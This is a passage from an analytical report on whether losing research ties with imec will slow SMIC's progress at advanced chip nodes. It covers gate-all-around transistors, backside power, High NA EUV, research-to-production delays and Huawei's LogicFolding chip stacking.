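China's own research may also reduce the harm. In *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, Chen and Esposito (2026) linked Chinese patents to earlier papers that used the same technical phrases. Between 2000 and 2025, the share of these links that went to Chinese papers rose from 1% to 26%, while the American share fell from 32% to 17%. Chinese papers also led American ones in semiconductors. Chen and Esposito conclude that restricting China's access to American science is becoming less effective.

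Part of the change comes from the growth of Chinese science. If a phrase appears in many papers, the method divides the credit among the countries that published them, so a country that publishes more gets more credit even for ideas that began elsewhere. Chen and Esposito also looked at where each phrase first appeared. Among phrases more than ten years old, 41% came from the United States and 3% from China. Among newer phrases, 46% came from China and 12% from the United States.

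The newer phrases are good evidence that Chinese inventors increasingly build on Chinese research. But the study describes a trend and does not test what happens when a government cuts research ties. It also measures scientists' published ideas, which Chinese engineers could read with or without foreign colleagues.

### What carries over to chip processes

None of these studies measures logic nodes or yields, and none covers only the chip industry. Patents and citations are weak substitutes for node and yield data. Many improvements in yield come from small changes to settings, which a chipmaker would rather keep secret than patent. A company can also file more patents because it is in trouble. If SMIC's engineers invent ten ways to print fine lines without EUV, the company may gain ten patents and still have a more expensive process than TSMC's.

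Patent counts also depend on where companies expect to do business, so they can change without any change in engineering ability. American applications for patents in China fell by 12% to 40% in restricted fields compared with others, according to *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025). The same study suggests that some Chinese companies may have filed fewer patents abroad because their American market was shrinking.

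The studies are more useful for showing what the loss depends on. In the estimate for Chinese science, it depends on how much of the work involved Americans and how badly projects suffered without them. The share of SMIC's work that involved imec may be small, since their joint venture covered one node and SMIC may never have belonged to imec's core programmes. If the multiplier of four applied, SMIC would lose 4% of the value of its process development if imec had contributed 1% of it, and 20% if imec had contributed 5%. Both shares are hypothetical, and nobody has measured the multiplier for a chip factory.

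Losing a research partner might hurt a chip factory more or less than it hurts a laboratory. SMIC can put hundreds of engineers on a problem and test their ideas on its own production line, which few professors can do. But imec's role is closer to a senior scientist's, since it helps decide which materials and designs are worth trying, and the Chinese researchers who lost senior American partners appear to have suffered most.

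The researchers also published almost as many papers as before, but fewer were outstanding. By analogy, a similar loss in chipmaking might affect only SMIC's yield or costs, not its launch dates.

The effects on training will take longer to appear. Flynn and colleagues found that ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes, which will eventually mean fewer engineers who bring American training back to China. Those who graduated in the United States became 4% less likely to stay. Some of those who left will have taken their skills to China earlier than they otherwise would have, so the same tensions may increase the number of experienced people available to Chinese companies for a few years.

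## Whether exclusion matters more beyond the FinFET

SMIC made its 7nm-class chips with FinFETs, a type of transistor that other companies had used in commercial chips for years. Later nodes depend on four newer technologies: gate-all-around transistors, power delivery from the back of the wafer, stacked transistors, and EUV lithography. No known logic chip made in China uses any of them. Companies also did much of the work of turning these technologies into products after imec began closing its programmes to Chinese companies, so defenders of exclusion can argue that most of its effect is still to come.

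### What changes after the FinFET

In a gate-all-around transistor, current flows through several stacked silicon sheets, and the gate surrounds each one. The gate controls a sheet better than a fin, so the transistor leaks less when off. To make the sheets, engineers grow alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, cut the stack into narrow strips, and etch away the silicon-germanium. They then fill the gaps, each around 10nm high, with insulator and metal.

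SMIC's experience with FinFETs would help it cut the strips, which is much like cutting tall, narrow fins. SMIC would still have to learn how to remove one material without damaging the other, and how to coat the sheets evenly inside such small gaps. None of the steps requires EUV light, although Samsung, TSMC and Intel all use EUV elsewhere on their gate-all-around chips.

Backside power delivery moves the wires that supply electricity behind the transistors, which leaves more room at the front for wires that carry signals. Engineers build the transistors, bond the wafer face down to another one, grind away almost all of the original silicon, and make contacts from the back. The contacts must line up with transistors a few tens of nanometres wide, which is harder because bonding can distort the wafer. Engineers gain little experience with these steps from making FinFETs. China has some related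 experience, since YMTC bonds pairs of wafers to make its memory chips.

Stacked transistors, or complementary FETs (CFETs), are further off. Logic cells contain two types of transistor, n and p, which now sit side by side with a gap between them. A CFET puts one type on top of the other. Imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* presents it as the likely successor to gate-all-around. According to imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies*, cells could shrink to three wiring tracks tall, compared with 5.7 on SMIC's N+3. A company that has not mastered making one set of sheets would struggle to build a second set on top of it.

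EUV also requires skills that engineers don't learn from working with DUV. An EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy as a DUV photon (their wavelengths are 13.5 nm and 193 nm), so the same dose contains far fewer photons, and random variation in where they land matters more. A fine line can break where too few photons hit the photoresist. Engineers reduce these defects by adjusting the photoresist, dose, mask and etching together, which takes practice on an EUV machine.

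### What imec's partners are learning

Imec's partners can practise with these technologies before they need them. In early 2026 imec opened a 2,000-square-metre cleanroom extension for NanoIC, its pilot line for chips beyond 2nm. Chipmakers, toolmakers, materials suppliers and universities work there "side by side" with imec's researchers, as Van den hove put it in *imec opens NanoIC pilot line to drive innovation in sub-2 nm SoC*, a report by the trade site optics.org.

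The extension houses ASML's newest High NA EUV scanner, which has a numerical aperture of 0.55 instead of 0.33. This lowers the theoretical limit on half-pitch from about 10nm to about 6nm. TrendForce put the price at roughly $400 million and reported that imec expected to finish qualifying the machine by the end of 2026.

Partners already had access to an earlier High NA model in a laboratory that imec and ASML run together in Veldhoven, the Netherlands. Imec reports electrical tests on metal lines that repeat every 20nm, printed with a single High NA exposure. Standard EUV machines need more than one exposure for lines closer together than about 26nm.

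Partners keep some of what they learn in Veldhoven to themselves. Imec's *Preparing High NA EUV for high-volume manufacturing* says that chipmakers can develop "private High NA EUV use cases" before they have a working scanner in their own factories. They can choose a photoresist and find good exposure settings in advance, which gives them a real head start. Van den hove said the new scanner would give partners "a decisive advantage", according to IO+'s *imec receives most advanced chipmaking system*, though he was promoting imec's services.

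Imec has also made progress with stacked transistors, partly through work with Intel, TSMC and the chip designer Arm. eeNews Europe reported that imec had raised the share of upper transistors that survive manufacturing from 11% to 79%. A modern phone processor has more than ten billion transistors, so 79% is still far too low for a product. Partners are more likely than readers of the published figures to learn why the other 21% failed.

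Without EUV machines, SMIC could not use much of this work today. It would gain more from research on etching silicon sheets, connecting to transistors from the back of the wafer and controlling heat. For example, imec found ways to reduce the peak temperature of a design with memory stacked on an AI processor from 140.7°C to 70.8°C. Chinese designers who stack chips because they cannot shrink them also have to deal with heat.

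### How long research takes to reach production

If research takes five to ten years to reach production, the effects of a closure in 2024 would appear between about 2029 and 2034. Imec's planning figure for its joint programmes is three to eight years, but the history of the new technologies suggests five to ten is more realistic.

| Technology | Research milestone | Production | Years between |
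|---|---|---|---|
| Gate-all-around | 2016: imec shows transistors made of stacked silicon nanowires | 2022 (Samsung), late 2025 (TSMC) | 6 to 9½ |
| Backside power | 2019: early design studies | 2025 (Intel) | About 6 |
| Stacked transistors | 2018: imec describes a process | Around 2030 at the earliest | 12 or more |
| High NA EUV | 2024: joint laboratory opens | 2026 (Intel) | 2 |

The gate-all-around case fits the range of five to ten years well if the delay starts with imec's 2016 result. Researchers at imec had made a gate-all-around transistor as early as 1990, and starting there would give a delay of 32 years. The 2016 result is a better starting point because imec's engineers made those transistors with a sequence of steps close to the one that factories used for FinFETs.

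Stacked transistors have taken longer. According to SemiWiki's *CFET (Complementary FET) Wiki*, imec first described a process for them in 2018 and projected that the design could halve the area of standard cells. Chipmakers are still researching them. The VLSI Symposium's *2026 IEEE Symposium on VLSI Technology Images and Captions* includes a Samsung paper on stacked transistors with a gate pitch of 42nm, compared with 57nm on N+3.

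The two years for High NA cover only the last stage of the work. ASML (2024) said the joint laboratory had taken years to build, and expected volume production in 2025 or 2026. According to Cutress (2026), in *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*, Intel confirmed in July 2026 that it was using High NA for some layers of laptop processors already shipping to customers. Intel had installed its own scanner in Oregon by April 2024, so it is unclear how much the laboratory in Veldhoven helped.

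The range of 2029 to 2034 also assumes a company at the frontier. SMIC has been about five years behind, so a closure in 2024 would affect its production between 2034 and 2039. The closure of imec's leading-edge programmes around 2020 was more important. If research takes five to ten years to reach production at the frontier, that closure should affect SMIC's production between 2030 and 2035, about two years later than imec's planning figure implies. SMIC's engineers would notice the loss a few years sooner, when they began developing the process.

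Imec showed its nanowire transistors a year after it agreed to work with SMIC on 14nm, so SMIC's engineers may have heard about the early research. They are more likely to have missed the later work on making gate-all-around transistors reliable enough to sell.

### Chinese research and designs already on sale

Chinese researchers have also worked on these transistors. In late 2019 a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Microelectronics reported gate-all-around transistors in which the current flows vertically. The institute's researchers have also made more conventional transistors from stacked sheets. In 2025 a team at Peking University reported a gate-all-around transistor that used bismuth oxyselenide, which forms very thin layers, instead of silicon. Another group at the university has built a "flip FET", with one type of transistor on the front of the wafer and the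 other on the back.

This research shows that Chinese groups understand the physics and can make working samples. Some of their designs may be better than the industry's. But a university team can publish a good result from a small number of transistors, while a factory has to make billions of them work on every chip. To close that gap, China would need a pilot line that runs whole wafers through the full process.

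SMIC would benefit from following a proven design. In 2016 chipmakers still had to decide whether to use wires or sheets, how wide to make them and how many to stack. Intel's Panther Lake processor has both gate-all-around transistors and backside power, and anyone can now buy a laptop with one and cut the chip open to see what Intel chose.

A good yield is harder to copy, and even companies with research partners struggle to reach one. Samsung was a core partner of imec and the first company to produce gate-all-around chips, but news reports over the next few years described its yields as low. Most large customers chose TSMC's 3nm process, which still used FinFETs.

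Rapidus, Japan's new chipmaker, shows that a newcomer with good partners can learn quickly. Japanese companies and the government launched it in 2022, and it sent more than a hundred engineers to work with IBM in Albany. By July 2025 it had working gate-all-around test transistors for a 2nm process. But Rapidus could also buy EUV machines, so we can't separate the effect of its partners from that of its equipment. We can also infer little about yield from test transistors.

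SMIC may also be able to delay moving to gate-all-around transistors for a while. STEEL Team and colleagues outline two further processes SMIC could develop without EUV. They estimate that the first, a hypothetical N+4, could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, the density of TSMC's N5. SMIC would narrow the gate pitch to 54nm, close to what Intel achieved without EUV on its 10nm process, and reduce the gap between n and p transistors, as Intel and TSMC have done. Exclusion from imec would matter less because SMIC would still be following steps other companies have already taken.

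The second, N+5, could reach about 164 million by moving power wiring and some contacts to the back of the wafer. Lost research ties could hurt more here, because SMIC would have to learn to thin wafers and align the contacts from behind. STEEL Team and colleagues expect each step to be harder and more expensive than the last, and neither process is known to exist.

### Stacking layers instead of shrinking transistors

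Huawei has chosen another way to raise density. Its method, LogicFolding, divides a circuit between two chips and bonds them face to face, so that some signals take a short vertical hop instead of travelling along a wire. He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's chip business, explains the method in *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (2026). The main measure of progress is the spacing, or pitch, of the copper links between the chips:

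number of links ≈ chip area / pitch²

Each of the two chips in the Kirin 9050 Pro measures about 121 mm², according to IT之家. At a spacing of 1.5 micrometres, that area fits about 54 million links, close to the 50 million that He Tingbo reports. Only 10% to 15% of the links carry signals. She says that Huawei already has test chips with a spacing of 1 micrometre for 2027 and expects to reach 0.72 micrometres within three years, which would allow more than 200 million links. Links in some of the most advanced commercial logic chips are about 10 micrometres apart.

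In Huawei's measurements, the new chip's AI processor used 66% less power than the Kirin 9030 Pro's at the same performance, its graphics processor 58% less and its fastest CPU core 41% less. Shorter wires account for part of the savings. Huawei also used the extra space for more transistors, which can do the same work at a lower speed and voltage.

Heat is still a problem in some cases. The chip's signal processor used 25% less power than the old chip's, but it was also 40% smaller, so it gave off more heat per square millimetre. The other main processors also give off more heat per square millimetre than the old chip when they run at full speed.

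It is less clear how much logic Huawei has stacked. Geekerwan, a technology video channel, had a laboratory cut the chip open, and Bùi reports that each main processor spans both layers. In the fastest core, most of the circuits that do calculations are in the upper chip and the caches are in the lower one. *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) also describes the lower chip as mostly cache and input/output circuits. AMD already sells processors with extra cache on a separate layer, although Huawei's links between layers are much denser. In *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law* (May 2026), TechInsights concluded that there was "little new here" and pointed to problems with cost, heat and design software.

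That judgement now looks too dismissive. Downing cites a Bloomberg report that Qualcomm will license the LogicFolding patents, which suggests that a leading American chip designer sees some value in them, or at least wants to avoid a dispute. According to IT之家, the investment bank Bernstein estimates that the Kirin 9050 Pro cut Huawei's gap with Apple from about four years to three. Chinese universities are helping with the software too, and researchers at Peking University have announced a prototype tool for laying out LogicFolding chips.

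The long-term target is harder to judge. Huawei (2026) expects its chips to reach a transistor density "equivalent to" a 1.4nm process by 2031. STEEL Team and colleagues put Huawei's roadmap at 215 million transistors per square millimetre in 2030 and 295 million in 2031, by a measure that gives N+3 about 114 million. Stacking two layers of N+3 would be enough for the first figure and stacking three would be enough for the second, so Huawei could meet both without shrinking its transistors. Other companies can stack chips too, and an AMD AI processor due in 2026 would reach 460 million by the same measure.

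Each extra layer also needs its own processed silicon, so stacking uses more wafers to fit more transistors in the same space, whereas a new node gets more transistors from each wafer. Stacking can be worthwhile in a phone, where space and battery life are limited. It helps less with AI chips if SMIC's main problem is how many good wafers it can produce.

LogicFolding weakens the case that exclusion will matter more in the future, because Huawei can improve its chips for several years without gate-all-around transistors. Chinese engineers are also gaining experience with bonding, alignment and wafer distortion that they could later use for backside power. Imec's research on stacking and heat might have helped them learn faster, but they have shipped a product without it.

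### Whether machines or know-how would run out first

He Tingbo attributes Huawei's change of direction to equipment, writing that shrinking transistors beyond 7nm requires EUV, "which cannot be accessed". She also says in Yicai Global's *Huawei Proposes Tau Scaling Law to Replace Moore's Law in Chip Industry* that Huawei's chips entered a "saturation stage" after the Kirin 9030 Pro.

A new process needs both machines and people who know how to use them, so whichever arrives last sets the date:

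first production = the later of (machines ready, process know-how ready)

Until China has an EUV machine that a factory can use, better knowledge of EUV would not bring production forward. The lack of such a machine, rather than the loss of research ties, therefore limits SMIC at the nodes that need EUV.

This could change once China has such a machine. Suppose, for illustration, that one is ready in 2032 and engineers need four years of practice to develop a process for it. If they can start only when the machine arrives, production begins in 2036. If they had been able to practise in Leuven from 2028, it could have begun in 2032. In this example, exclusion has no effect on production until 2032, then delays it by four years.

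Four years may be a reasonable estimate for a beginner. Intel, which already had EUV experience, took about 27 months from installing its first High NA scanner to using it for some layers in volume production. SMIC would have to learn standard EUV on a less mature machine, with fewer experienced suppliers. The delay could be shorter if China hired engineers who had developed EUV processes elsewhere, or if SMIC began practising on a prototype before the machine was ready for a factory.

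However, restoring the 2018 research ties might not have removed the whole delay. Export rules cover unpublished technology as well as machines, so they might have kept SMIC's engineers away from imec's EUV scanners even if SMIC had been a member. In that case, export controls would have caused the delay, and imec's withdrawal would have added little to it.

SMIC could in principle develop both gate-all-around transistors and backside power with DUV machines, so a lack of know-how could hold it back even while the EUV ban lasts. But gate-all-around would bring SMIC smaller gains without EUV, because the transistors would leak less but could not be packed much more tightly. SMIC has less reason to hurry to gate-all-around while it can still improve its FinFETs and Huawei can stack them. Backside power would raise density even without EUV, so it is the technology where exclusion is most likely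 to slow SMIC before China has its own EUV machine.
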